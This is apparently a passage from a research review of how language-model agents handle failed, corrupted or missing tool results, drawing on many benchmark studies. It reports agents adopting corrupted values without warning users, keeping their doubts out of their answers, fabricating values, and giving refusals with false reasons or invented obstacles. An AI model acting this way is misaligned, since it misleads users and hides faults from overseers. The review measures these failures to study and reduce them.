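| Result of the call | Trials | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|---|
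| Explicit error | 936 | 91.3% |
| Plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% |
| Success, with no fault | 306 | 26.8% |

The rates for the three explicit errors were within one percentage point of each other, even though a timeout needs only a retry and a missing tool needs a new plan. Agents seem to respond mainly to the error message. In 39% of the corrupted trials, they used or reported the wrong value as if it were correct, and sometimes explained away its conflict with something earlier in the conversation.

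The 58.8% probably overstates how often agents detected the corruption. If they would have complained about 26.8% of results anyway, the corruption prompted a reaction in about 44% of trials, since (58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8) = 0.44. The same correction gives 88% for explicit errors. The 58.8% is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 45.7% to 71.2%.

An agent that noticed a fault but said nothing counts as having missed it. The instruction to keep working towards the goal if a tool behaved unexpectedly may have encouraged silence.

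The choice of models is another limit. The six models tested were two versions each of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3, all small or dated when the paper appeared in October 2026. Stronger agents might detect more faults.

### Reasoning models noticed less

Each model family in Kraishan's study had a reasoning variant, which generates lengthy reasoning before it acts, and an ordinary instruct variant. The table shows the reasoning variant's rate minus the instruct variant's, in percentage points, for the same tasks and faults.

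| Family | Noticed the fault | Changed the next action | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | −6.2 | +4.3 | −1.9 |
| DeepSeek | −4.0 | +8.7 | −3.2 |
| Qwen | −16.6 | +17.8 | −2.5 |
| All pairs | −9.3 | +10.4 | −2.4 |

Across all pairs, the reasoning variants noticed fewer faults and changed their next action more often, but the difference in recovery is small enough to be chance. Qwen is the only family with a clear difference in both noticing faults and changing the next action. DeepSeek's result may be partly due to its reasoning variant sometimes writing tool calls as ordinary text, which the harness didn't run.

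For at least two reasons, these results don't establish that reasoning makes agents careless. A reasoning variant may notice a problem while deliberating and act on it without mentioning it, which would lower its detection score. A changed next action is also an ambiguous sign of adaptation, because Kraishan counts any call with a different tool or different arguments, even if the agent has accepted a corrupted value and moved on to the next step of its plan. Still, the results give no reason to choose a reasoning variant for its handling of faults.

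### Why a warning helped in one study and not the other

In 480 of the trials, Kraishan used a prompt much like the calculator warning, instructing the two Claude models to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was what they expected. Detection rose by 0.6 percentage points for the instruct variant and 2.5 for the reasoning variant, but both increases could be due to chance. Detection of corrupted values alone fell from 60.6% to 59.6%.

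Kraishan suggests that the task explains the difference. The calculator models judged a single output on request, whereas Kraishan's agents had to spot an anomaly while carrying out a plan. The calculator models were also told outright that the tool could be wrong, whereas the agents were only asked to check.

A third likely reason is that the models with a calculator could check its result. A model can work out 9 × (20 + 7) for itself, but not today's share price or how many files are in a folder. When told to check those, it may have nothing to compare them with. The warning also didn't help with the object detector, which suggests that warnings do little for a model that can't check the output well. But Kraishan tested only one sentence on one model family, which is too little to rule out better prompts.

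### What counts as recovery

Kraishan measured recovery by comparing the final state of the simulated environment with the state the same model had reached on the same task without a fault. A trial counted as recovered only if every field matched. This comparison avoids blaming the fault for failures on tasks the model couldn't do anyway.

The baseline is the 63.3% agreement between two clean runs. Agreement ranged from 84.4% for the Claude instruct model to 41.7% for three of the other models.

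| Condition | Same final state as a clean run | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 63.3% | 0.0 |
| Timeout | 59.6% | 0.5 |
| Renamed parameter | 59.2% | 1.9 |
| Corrupted value | 60.4% | 0.6 |
| Missing tool | 39.9% | 1.5 |

Only the missing tool clearly reduced recovery. The recovery measure covers only what the agent changed, so the 60.4% for corrupted values doesn't show that agents dealt with the corruption. If a user asks for an account balance and the agent reports a false one, the trial counts as a full recovery because the account is unchanged.

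For the same reason, it is hard to tell whether noticing a fault helps. Agents recovered in 55.6% of the trials where they noticed the fault and 55.7% of those where they didn't. But agents noticed corrupted values least often, and those rarely changed the final state, so any benefit of noticing is obscured when all faults are pooled. Among trials with the same kind of fault, the odds of recovery were about 1.5 times as high when the agent noticed it. Some of that gap seems to reflect differences between models, and once Kraishan adjusted for them, the remaining effect could have been chance.

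### When the fault persists or another route exists

In Kraishan's study, one more call was enough to replace a corrupted value. Zhu and colleagues also tested lasting faults in ToolMaze, a benchmark of 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools. They ran each task without a fault and with four kinds of fault, which were either explicit or silent and either one-time or lasting. When a lasting fault left no other way to complete the task, the agent succeeded if it stopped and reported the failure.

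They ran the faulty tasks with a standard prompt that didn't mention faults, and again with a prompt that warned the agent that tools may fail. The warning also told it to check that results were coherent and usable, and to stop if no approach would work. The table gives success rates for four of the nine models, with the rate under the standard prompt before each arrow and the rate under the warning after it.

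| Model | No fault | One-time error | Lasting error | One-time silent fault | Lasting silent fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 49.0 → 75.5% | 27.0 → 39.5% | 5.8 → 27.8% | 6.0 → 25.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 59.8 → 65.3% | 30.0 → 42.5% | 6.8 → 43.3% | 9.0 → 34.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 69.8% | 68.0 → 71.3% | 34.8 → 46.8% | 12.0 → 25.5% | 9.8 → 19.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.8% | 60.0 → 66.3% | 32.5 → 37.0% | 8.0 → 14.8% | 8.5 → 17.0% |

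With the standard prompt, silent faults caused almost every task to fail, even when a single retry would have fixed the problem. Zhu and colleagues also measured the recovery rate, which is how often agents that encountered a fault responded to it correctly. With the warning, the nine models' combined recovery rate was 81.4% for one-time errors but only 27.7% for one-time silent faults. The rate was 38.1% for lasting errors and 17.6% for lasting silent faults.

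These silent faults were much easier to spot than Kraishan's. Zhu and colleagues told the model that generated them to make each one obvious to a human or AI reader. Examples include a city temperature of −50 °C, a count of ten items beside a list of two, and a confirmed booking with no booking number. The fault was usually evident from the reply itself, which probably explains why the warning helped here and Kraishan's line didn't.

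The results don't separate noticing a fault from knowing how to respond to it, because the longer prompt also told agents what to do when a fault occurred. Both prompts told agents never to replace a tool's result with their own knowledge, which may have discouraged them from questioning the result.

Larger models were only slightly better at recovering. Among the six open-weight models, success on tasks without a fault was 17.9 points higher for a tenfold increase in size, but recovery was only 4.9 points higher. Six models are too few to establish a reliable trend, and they differ in training. Still, these figures give little reason to expect larger versions of Kraishan's models to have recovered much more often.

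Agents recovered best from a lasting fault when another tool could directly replace the broken one. With the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 70% of these tasks when the fault was explicit and 48% when it was silent. Its success rate fell to 35% and 16% when the only alternative was a different sequence of several tools, and to 21% and 12% when there was no alternative and it had to stop and say so.

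*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) made alternative routes harder to find. Agents had to search 1,665 tools to complete 327 retail tasks, each needing at least five different tools. The benchmark blocks a useful tool by replacing it with one that returns an error, silently returns a useless value, or does something related but different. Every task keeps at least one working route.

When only one route was left, silent failures gave the lowest accuracy of the three for all four models in this comparison. The models could in principle have noticed these faults, since the false values were absurd or impossible, such as a refund status of "tuna".

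The length of the remaining route made a large difference. GPT-5.4 completed 51.9% of tasks with nothing blocked, about 30% when only one route was left, and 11.4% when that route was the longest one. These figures combine all three kinds of substitute, so they measure how well the agent finds another route and don't isolate how it handles silent faults.

In failed runs with blocked tools, 71.1% of the calls that made no progress came after the model had found at least one tool that would have helped. When an agent tried to finish with a wrong answer, Liu and colleagues told it to keep exploring, up to five times, but most models improved by less than five points.

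Models also failed in different ways when tools were blocked. GPT-5.4 usually reported that it couldn't find the answer (80.6% of failed runs), while Gemini 3.5 Flash usually kept searching until the run ended (85.1%). DeepSeek V4 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B mostly gave a wrong answer that no relevant tool output supported.

Results from a third benchmark are more optimistic, but mainly for explicit faults. In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2025) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o on 20 scheduling, travel, support and shopping tasks, with faults in roughly one call in six. Agents completed 98.75% of tasks when the faults were timeouts, 97.5% when they were truncated replies and 93.75% when the service refused calls for exceeding a rate limit. Each figure comes from 80 runs, so the highest and lowest differ by four runs.

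Of these faults, the truncated replies are the closest to a silent one, but the 97.5% doesn't show that agents noticed them. The missing part may not have mattered, and Gupta doesn't count altered replies when measuring recovery. For explicit errors, a simple agent that alternates between reasoning and tool calls recovered from 38 of 47, and one that also writes reflections on its failures recovered from 35 of 52. The difference could be due to chance, but neither it nor Kraishan's result for reasoning variants suggests that more deliberation helps.

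### How one wrong reading becomes a wrong action

A corrupted value can cause most of its harm several steps after an agent receives it. Suppose a user asks an agent to invest half of an account's cash in shares and then tell an accountant how much is left. The account holds $10,000, and each share costs $50.

1. The agent asks for the balance. The tool returns $14,000 with the status "ok", which is 40% too high.
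2. The agent halves the balance and decides to spend $7,000.
3. It asks for the share price and gets the correct answer, $50.
4. It orders 140 shares instead of 100. The account has enough money, so the order goes through.
5. It tells the accountant that $7,000 is left, when the true figure is $3,000.

Only the first reply was wrong. The agent did the arithmetic correctly, every later call was valid, and the successful order may even have seemed to confirm the balance. Checking the balance again after the order would have exposed the error, but the agent had no particular reason to check.

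If the user had asked the agent to invest all the cash, the order for $14,000 would have failed. The silent fault would then have produced an explicit error, but about the order rather than the balance. An agent that responds by trying a smaller order may never find out that the balance was wrong.

PlanBench-XL measures how often agents carry bad values forward like this. When a tool failed silently, agents used the value it returned as an input to a later call in 42.2% of cases. The rate was 55.9% for GPT-5.4 and 75.5% for Llama 3.3 70B. After explicit errors the rate was zero, partly because an error message contains no value to pass on. Agents still sometimes kept searching for tools that would use the missing value, as if the failed call had worked.

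PlanBench-XL also rejects calls whose inputs come from an unreliable tool, a safeguard the trading account in the example lacks. It rejected 12.0% of all calls when the blocked tools failed silently and 9.7% when they returned errors. That gap is much smaller than the one between 42.2% and zero, partly because the benchmark contains other unreliable tools, which have warnings in their descriptions.

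The other two benchmarks give examples instead of rates. Gupta reports that when a service changed the format of its replies, errors spread through later calls. In one ToolMaze run, an agent accepted a corrupted reading and passed it to a tool that adjusts the temperature. In another, the agent recognised that the data were corrupted but called the next tool anyway.

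## Why do agents use tool results they have reason to doubt?

Language-model agents often pass on tool results they have good reason to doubt, usually without warning the user. An agent may do this even when it can answer the question correctly without the tool, or when it has just written that the result looks wrong. Agents also ignore correct results, so simply making them more suspicious would not solve the problem.

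### Wrong results that replace right answers

Yang and colleagues gave 14 models three tools and corrupted only the part of each reply that affected the answer. For 418 factual questions, they had another model rewrite the web search results to support a false answer that was once true or is easy to confuse with the right one. The sub-agent, a separate language model, summarised documents, and they replaced one main claim in each summary. One altered summary described the Transformer, a neural network built on attention, as using convolution. The code executor ran Python for 300 arithmetic problems. They multiplied or divided every number it printed by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and in half of the problems also flipped the sign.

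| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The override rates cover only questions the models could answer alone, so ignorance is only part of the explanation. All 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after reading corrupted search results. The four GPT models solved 85–94% of the arithmetic problems alone, but gave the executor's wrong number on 49–60% of those they could solve.

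No model resisted wrong results from all three tools. Muse Glimmer adopted only 4.9% of the wrong code results but 67.7% of the wrong search results. Yang and colleagues also tested four stronger models (Grok 4.6, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5) on 90 of the search questions. These models adopted 49–59% of the wrong results and had override rates of 33–40%, though the override rates are imprecise because there were so few questions.

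Models rejected many errors that were easy to spot. They adopted 56.3% of wrong code results that kept the right sign, but only 14.7% of those with the sign flipped. They adopted 13.0% of wrong results for addition and 57.1% for logarithms, which are much harder to check by hand. In the search test, models still accepted answers of the wrong kind, such as "11" for the name of a chancellor, 12.6% of the time.

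Reasoning before answering made both sizes of Qwen3 somewhat less likely to adopt plausible errors from each of the three tools. For example, the smaller model's adoption rate for errors in code results fell from 52.2% to 39.4%. In Kraishan's study, reasoning variants noticed fewer faults than ordinary ones, but the study measured what agents wrote after a tool call, not their final answers.

The errors also compound when a task needs two tools. On 54 tasks that required looking up a fact and then calculating with it, accuracy fell from over 98% to 20–26% when both tools were wrong. The highest override rate, 91.9%, came from multiple-choice questions about long documents. That figure is less reliable because the models scored only 40.3% there without the tool and each question had four options, so some of the answers they supposedly knew were probably lucky guesses.

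### Doubts that don't reach the user

Yang and colleagues had access to the full reasoning of two of the Qwen models, so they could check what the models wrote before adopting a wrong value. With the code executor, the two models mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of these runs and stated the correct value in 73% and 64%. With web search, they mentioned a conflict in 50% and 59% and stated the correct value in 18% and 29%.

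These figures slightly overstate how often the reasoning included doubts about the value itself, because remarks about rounding or formatting also counted as conflicts. For two GPT models, only summaries of the reasoning were available, and conflicts appeared in the summaries for 4–15% of runs. The full reasoning may have included fewer doubts, or the summaries may have left them out.

The agents rarely told the user about these doubts. Across search and code, only 4.2% of the answers that adopted a corrupted value included a warning. Most of those warnings came from Muse Glimmer, which included one in about half of the search answers where it adopted a corrupted value. Excluding that model, the rate was 1.5%.

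The internal activations of three open-weight models also differed between correct and corrupted code results. Yang and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to distinguish correct results from wrong ones in cases where the model had accepted the result. The probes used activations from just after the first tool result, before the model had written anything more. They scored between 0.993 and 1.000, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

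The probes show that the model's activations differ between correct and incorrect results, but not that the model represents the incorrect ones as false. The difference could be superficial. For example, 2.5 + 1.125 is 3.625, but multiplying that by 1.37 gives 4.96625, which has more decimal places than the sum should have. A probe might detect such patterns without any information about the correct answer.

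Agents do much better when only one result is wrong and the later ones are sound. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, started from successful runs on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts. It replaced one tool result that the answer depended on with a wrong one, then let the agent continue with unaltered tools. Across 3,175 such runs with three models, 87.5% of the judged runs still reached the correct answer. Depending on the condition, GPT-4.1 recovered in 94–98% of cases and Llama 3.3 70B in 71–78%.

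Most of these recoveries were silent. In 54.8% of the judged runs, the agent reached the correct answer without acknowledging that earlier evidence was wrong. Agents often noticed when evidence was missing or obviously irrelevant, but usually not when it was fluent and wrong. They may have used the newer result without resolving the conflict. The user then gets the right answer, but nobody learns that the tool is faulty, just as a sensor failure can go unnoticed when a robot keeps walking. In Yang and colleagues' search test, by contrast, later searches returned the same false answer, so they could not correct the earlier evidence.

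In tests, agents giving financial advice also failed to question persistently corrupted data. Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDrift*, replayed 23-turn conversations for ten investors with seven models, once with clean market data and once with manipulated data. They reversed the 1-to-5 risk scale, so that Tesla's score of 5 became 1, and changed the volatility figures and headlines to match. No agent questioned the manipulated data in any of the 1,563 turns that included it.

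With the manipulated data, the agents recommended at least one stock that was too risky for the investor in 65–93% of turns, depending on the model. But they also did so in 46–78% of turns with clean data, partly because they had only ten stocks to choose from. The manipulation therefore caused only some of the bad advice. The standard measure of recommendation quality barely changed, because it doesn't account for the investor's tolerance for risk. The manipulation was deliberately extreme, but shifting each risk score by at most one point still produced 61% of the change in recommendations.

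*Sell Me This Stock*, a closely related study of eight models, reported a few detections. Claude Sonnet noticed a problem in about 2% of turns, but its recommendations didn't change. When agents cited a risk score, it was exactly the manipulated value 80% of the time. Asking the agents to verify their own work failed because they checked it against the same manipulated data. A comparison with the model's own knowledge flagged 99–100% of the manipulated turns on one frontier model, but the recommendations were no more suitable overall.

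### When is it right to defer to a tool?

Following a tool is often the better choice, even when the agent disagrees with it. Suppose an agent answers a certain kind of question correctly with probability m, and the tool is correct with probability t. Assume that their errors are independent and that two wrong answers never match. They then agree only when both are right, so they disagree with probability 1 − mt. When they disagree:

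P(tool is right) = t(1 − m) / (1 − mt)

P(agent is right) = m(1 − t) / (1 − mt)

The agent should choose the tool's answer whenever t is greater than m. The table is for a tool that is right 98% of the time. The accuracies in the first two rows are Yang and colleagues' averages for models without search and without the code executor.

| Agent's accuracy alone | Tool right when they disagree | Agent right when they disagree |
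|---|---|---|
| 54.7% | 95.7% | 2.4% |
| 85.3% | 87.8% | 10.4% |
| 99.0% | 32.9% | 66.4% |

Both probabilities have to fit the question at hand. An agent that gets half of all factual questions right may still be almost certain about Laika. The tool's reply can also reduce t. The logarithm of 637.1 to base 2.5 is about 7, so a negative result from an executor is almost certainly wrong, however reliable the executor usually is.

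The agent can also run a second check or give a short warning instead of simply choosing one of the two answers. In the second row, the tool is more likely to be right, but the agent is right often enough, in about one disagreement in ten, to justify either step. Failing to warn is therefore harder to defend than using the tool's answer.

The same approach gives the fault rate at which a tool stops improving accuracy. Six of Yang and colleagues' models answered 94.2% of questions correctly with correct search results, compared with an average of 52.7% without the tool. Suppose a fraction f of runs is corrupted and every corrupted run ends in a wrong answer. Accuracy is then the same with or without search when (1 − f) × 94.2% = 52.7%, which gives f ≈ 44%. For the code executor, the corresponding accuracies are 99.8% and 85.7%, and the break-even rate is 14%. A general habit of trusting tools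 can therefore improve overall accuracy even if it causes serious errors when a tool fails.

*Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) compared agents that received unreliable tool results with agents that received no evidence. Reliable results helped, but persistently misleading ones could leave agents worse off than if they had received no evidence.

The benefit of a single tool call is how much it raises the chance of a correct final answer compared with skipping it. In *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) approximated this for an agent that answers questions about images with tools such as object detectors. They asked the agent for its best answer before and after each of 15,782 calls. The call turned a wrong answer into a right one 11.8% of the time and a right answer into a wrong one 9.9% of the time, for an average gain of 1.9 percentage points. Adding a small classifier to skip unpromising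 calls reduced the number of calls per task from 2.73 to 1.02 while roughly preserving accuracy.

### Ignoring tools that are right

Models trained to solve mathematics problems with Python often rely too much on their own reasoning. *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to review more than 32,000 answers. In 40–60% of the wrong answers, the model's reasoning contradicted the code's output, and in over half of those conflicts the model kept its own conclusion. For every combination of four models and four problem sets, at least 15% of the errors were cases where the code was right but the model didn't use its output.

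In one example, the task was to find the square of the shortest distance from the origin to the curve y = x²/2 − 9. With u = x², the squared distance is u²/4 − 8u + 81, which has a minimum of 17 at u = 16. The code returned 17, but the model answered 18.

Xu and colleagues use the model's confidence in its own code to decide whether it should trust the code's output. At each token (a short piece of text), they take the highest probability the model gives to any next token. They combine these probabilities with a geometric mean, which is sensitive to low values. For example, if nineteen tokens score 0.99 and one scores 0.5, the mean is 0.957. If the mean is at least 0.96, the system inserts a sentence telling the model to believe the result. Otherwise, it tells the model to reconsider the code or its reasoning.

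The method raised average accuracy by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points across eight models, without further training. Any threshold from 0.93 to 0.98 worked well. But the score measures how confident the model was when it wrote the code, not whether the executor works. If the executor silently corrupted the output of confidently written code, the method would steer the model toward the wrong number. Xu and colleagues tested it only with code execution and on models of up to 32 billion parameters.

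*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested whether models use tools when their memory suggests a different answer. In 750 of its 1,000 tasks, the tool returns a value that deliberately conflicts with one the model may have memorised, and the model has to report the tool's value. The best of 19 models, Grok 4.3, did this properly in 86.3% of tasks. In most failures, the model never called the tool, which happened in 12–29% of tasks depending on the model. Seventeen of the models called the tool and then ignored its result in at most 5.5% of tasks, but Llama 3.1 8B did so in 30.4%.

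A model that always repeats the tool's value would do very well on Soni's *ToolFailBench* and very badly on Yang and colleagues' test, which measures the override rate. Neither test alone can measure good judgement about tools, because the tool's value is always the right answer in Soni's test and the corrupted value is always wrong in Yang and colleagues'. A better test would mix reliable and unreliable results and give the model some way to tell them apart.

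Search agents can score lower with an incomplete search tool than with no search tool. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested six models on difficult research questions after removing every document that supported the correct answer. The search tool still worked and returned related or irrelevant pages, so the agents had no sign that documents were missing. A model got credit for a question if at least one of four attempts was right. On average, the models scored 26.1% with no search tool and 6.2% with the incomplete one. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%.

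The agents relied too much on their own guesses when searching. More than half of their queries came from ideas in their own reasoning, not from anything they had found. When a search returned evidence for the correct answer, they used it less than a third of the time. But they also dropped correct answers from memory when the search found no support for them. Dropping them is reasonable if the search is working, because an extensive search will usually find support for a true answer, but it is a mistake when the collection is silently incomplete. The scores don't show how often the agents adopted a wrong answer from the remaining pages and how often they gave up.

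Agents that act in physical or simulated environments can also hold on to outdated beliefs, a tendency that *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) calls belief inertia. An agent's choice to trust itself or the tool may depend partly on whether it writes its own answer before seeing the tool's. The mathematics models had often written a long argument before they read the code's output, while an agent that begins with a web search may not have written an answer yet. None of these studies tested this idea directly.

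### Attempts to reduce overreliance

Yang and colleagues added one of three instructions to the prompts of six models. "Compare" told the model to check the tool's result against its own knowledge. "Verify" told it to check in a different way if the result conflicted with that knowledge. "Disclose" told it to state both sides of any conflict in its answer. The table gives the models' accuracy when the results were correct and their adoption of the results when they were corrupted.

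| Tool and measure | No instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, accuracy | 94.2% | 90.9% | 94.2% | 93.3% |
| Web search, adoption | 75.4% | 67.6% | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| Sub-agent, accuracy | 68.1% | 63.7% | 69.9% | 66.4% |
| Sub-agent, adoption | 39.0% | 29.3% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Code executor, accuracy | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Code executor, adoption | 40.2% | 31.2% | 30.4% | 38.6% |

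Verify offered the best balance, because it reduced adoption without lowering accuracy when the tools worked. Compare made some models less accurate when the tools worked. With correct search results, it lowered Qwen3-30B's accuracy from 90.7% to 71.5%. The search figures also overstate the instructions' effect, because the instructions changed how often models received a corrupted result. On questions where models received a corrupted result both with and without the instruction, Compare reduced adoption by 5.3 points and Verify by 4.0.

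Verify might work better outside this experiment, because here a second search returned the same false answer and the agent had no independent source to check. The code executor's fault was easier to detect. It multiplied every number it printed by the same factor, so a program that printed the number 1 would have revealed the fault immediately.

A warning to distrust tools also had a limited effect in the *ToolGate* study. Liu and colleagues inserted a report that a detector had not found an object clearly in the picture. The model's estimated probability that the object was visible fell from 0.993 with a correct report to 0.142 with the incorrect one. Telling the model to distrust tools that contradicted the image raised this probability only to 0.461.

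Labels on the search results had even less effect. When Yang and colleagues told the models to consider a reliability label, the models adopted results marked "Low" 70.3% of the time and those marked "High" 74.9% of the time. Naming the source as Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit or X made little difference. When the models weren't told to consider the labels, none of the labels had a clear effect.

They also tried further training on three open-weight models, with mixed results:

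- Supervised training on successful runs with correct search results reduced GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy by 11.0 points and increased adoption by 12.1. Adding examples of resisting wrong results didn't reliably help.
- Preference training, which used pairs of responses to teach the models to prefer resisting a false result over adopting it, lowered adoption in all three models. The largest drop was 4.7 points, at a cost of 1.7 points in accuracy.
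- Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, whether the search results were right or wrong, largely preserved accuracy but lowered adoption in only one model.

In a separate test, training Gemma-4-12B to imitate a teacher model's output probabilities reduced its accuracy with correct search results from 93.1% to between 58.6% and 73.0% and slightly increased adoption. All these training sets were small, with 258 examples or fewer for supervised training, so the results provide little evidence about what larger-scale training could achieve.

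Making a model reject a wrong tool result doesn't ensure that it finds the right answer. Yang and colleagues used activation steering, which changes a network's internal activations while it runs. They measured the average difference between activations after corrupted and correct code results, then added that difference as the model generated its answer. Adding a small amount reduced Qwen3-30B's adoption of corrupted results from 58% to 45% and raised its accuracy with those results from 23% to 29%, without reducing accuracy when results were correct. At the strongest setting, adoption fell to 3%, but accuracy with correct results also fell, from 100% to 10%. In Gemma-4-31B, even a small amount reduced accuracy with corrupted results from 17% to 7%.

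### What could explain the habit?

Training may reward models for following tools. In most training tasks the tools presumably work, so using their output leads to a correct answer. Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, found a pattern consistent with this when they gave agents a graph neural network as a tool for classifying documents. Agreement with the tool rose from 0.60 to 0.98 as the language model grew from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. But larger models may just be better at reading the tool's output. Yang and colleagues also found that larger models generally adopted fewer corrupted results.

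The supervised training experiment is a more direct test, because it rewarded models for using correct search results. If such training caused overreliance, adoption should have risen in all three models. Adoption rose clearly in GPT-OSS-20B, barely changed in Qwen3-30B and fell by 6.1 points in Gemma-4-31B. Training history does seem to affect whether models call tools. In Soni's control tasks, which needed no tool, Llama 3.1 70B called one 77.7% of the time and the similarly sized Qwen2.5 72B never did. That doesn't show which part of the training caused the difference, or that training affects how much models trust the results.

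Models may also use doubtful tool results because they treat the tool format as a sign of authority. Yang and colleagues tested this by presenting corrupted content as a tool result, as something the user had found, or as background text in the prompt.

| Content | Tool result | From the user | Background text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 75.4% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
| Sub-agent summary | 39.0% | 36.7% | 37.4% |
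| Code output | 40.2% | 1.8% | 3.8% |

For search and the sub-agent, the models adopted false content about as often, or more often, when it didn't come from a tool, so they seem to rely on whatever information they are given. The code results fit the authority explanation much better, but the prompt for the code tool also told the models to use the tool to solve the problem. They may have been following that instruction, and the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the tool's authority.

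Pressure to give an answer could also contribute. Yang and colleagues' search and code prompts required a final line with a short answer, and the financial agents had to recommend stocks at every turn. These requirements could explain why a model answers despite its doubts, but not why it chooses the tool's answer over a correct one it has already written down. The required format also left room for warnings, which Muse Glimmer often gave under the same search prompt. None of these experiments tested the effect of this pressure directly by running the same tasks with and without an explicit option to withhold the answer.

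## When the data or image never arrives, do models say so or invent it?

How often a model reports missing data depends on what it received instead and how far the prompt allows it to report the problem. An error message usually makes reporting more likely. Partial data and missing images are riskier because the model may continue as if it had everything it needed.

### Replies with no usable value

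Sethi and colleagues built 1,024 test items around 16 fictional internal systems, including a bank, a warehouse and a medical records service. Each item asks for an exact value that the model can get only from a tool. The harness forces the model to make at least one call, and every call returns the same unusable reply, so no retry can succeed. A second model gives each response one of four labels. The earlier bank-balance example covered three: honest reports, fabrications, and unfaithful refusals, which give a false reason for withholding the value. The fourth is a hedged answer, such as "The balance may be #Zx!!, but that looks corrupted".

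The dishonest rate is the combined share of fabrications and unfaithful refusals. An unfaithful refusal doesn't give the user a false number, but it hides the fault. A customer who is told that the assistant has no access to balances won't report a broken account service. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) describes similar inventions by deployed agents. When no response could satisfy all their rules, the agents made up plausible outside obstacles and presented them as fact.

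The main results cover the 688 items where the requested value is one the tool is described as returning. In the other 336, a model can truthfully cite the tool's limits when it refuses. In a sample of those items, a human reviewer rejected all ten of the judging model's "unfaithful refusal" labels. The table gives the dishonest rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash when prompted to base its answer on the tool's value.

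| What the tool returned | Status | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---|
| "[REDACTED]" | ok | 45.3% |
| A garbled value | ok | 23.3% |
| Old information or an unavailable value | ok | 18.6% |
| Data without the needed field | ok | 14.0% |
| An empty result | ok | 8.1% |
| Text that breaks off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| A server error | error | 0.0% |
| A timeout | error | 0.0% |

The overall rate was 14.10%, but it depends on the mix of faults. Across the six kinds of reply with the status "ok", it was 18.8%. The 45.3% may overstate the harm to users, because the fabrication label also covers answers that just repeat the unusable content. A user who reads that the balance is "[REDACTED]" is unlikely to act on it, whereas an invented sum could do real damage.

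Telling the model to rely on the tool explains only part of the problem, since the rate was still 10.17% without that instruction. Sethi and colleagues also examined the standard prompts of nine frameworks for building agents, and none specified what the model should do when a tool fails.

### A place to report the failure

The previous section left open whether models use bad results because the prompt demands an answer. Sethi and colleagues tested something close to this by giving the model a way to report failure. They told it to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" on a line before the answer. With this instruction, the dishonest rate fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. Of the 688 items, 92 changed from dishonest to honest and one changed the other way.

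Telling the model to verify the reply, without this status line, worked less well. The model still gave dishonest responses 6.54% of the time when this instruction was added to the prompt, and 4.51% when it replaced the instruction to rely on the tool. Sethi and colleagues conclude that the prompt needs to name failure as an acceptable result. That is plausible, but their instruction also lists which replies count as failures, including redacted placeholders, unreadable text and empty results. The list covers nearly all the faults in the benchmark, so it may account for some of the gain.

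The instruction also worked when added to other prompts, though less completely. With the prompt from CrewAI, one of the nine frameworks, it reduced the dishonest rate from 28.29% to 6.09% on eight systems held out for this test. Ordinary software can also read the status line. When the model wrote FAILED, the rest of its response was honest more than 99% of the time. A missing line is also a warning, because the model fabricated in nearly half of the cases where it left the line out.

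Every tool reply in the benchmark was unusable, so a model that wrote FAILED every time would get a perfect score. The benchmark therefore can't measure how often models would wrongly report failure in normal use. Most of the replies were also visibly unusable, so the results provide little evidence about how models handle plausible wrong values. Most of the evidence comes from one model, and the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, belongs to the same family.

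### Answers built on half the data

Kaynar and colleagues gave agents real files, databases and a local web server, and compared their final answers with known correct ones. They injected nine kinds of fault into 30 multi-step tasks, each of which could still be solved another way. The table covers 2,100 runs with a fault.

| Agent | Correct | Fabrication | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% |
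| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered almost as often as DeepSeek-V4. But when it didn't reach the right answer, it fabricated about half the time, compared with about a sixth of the time for DeepSeek-V4. A high success rate is therefore weak evidence of how an agent behaves when it fails.

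The kind of fault made a large difference too. These are the results for four of the nine:

| Fault | Correct | Fabrication | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed data | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

Partial data accounted for about a third of all fabrications, although it affected only about 15% of the runs. Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the kind of fault matters more than the model. The kind of fault explains 6.1% of the variation in fabrication and the model explains 3.8%, so neither predicts the outcome of a single run well.

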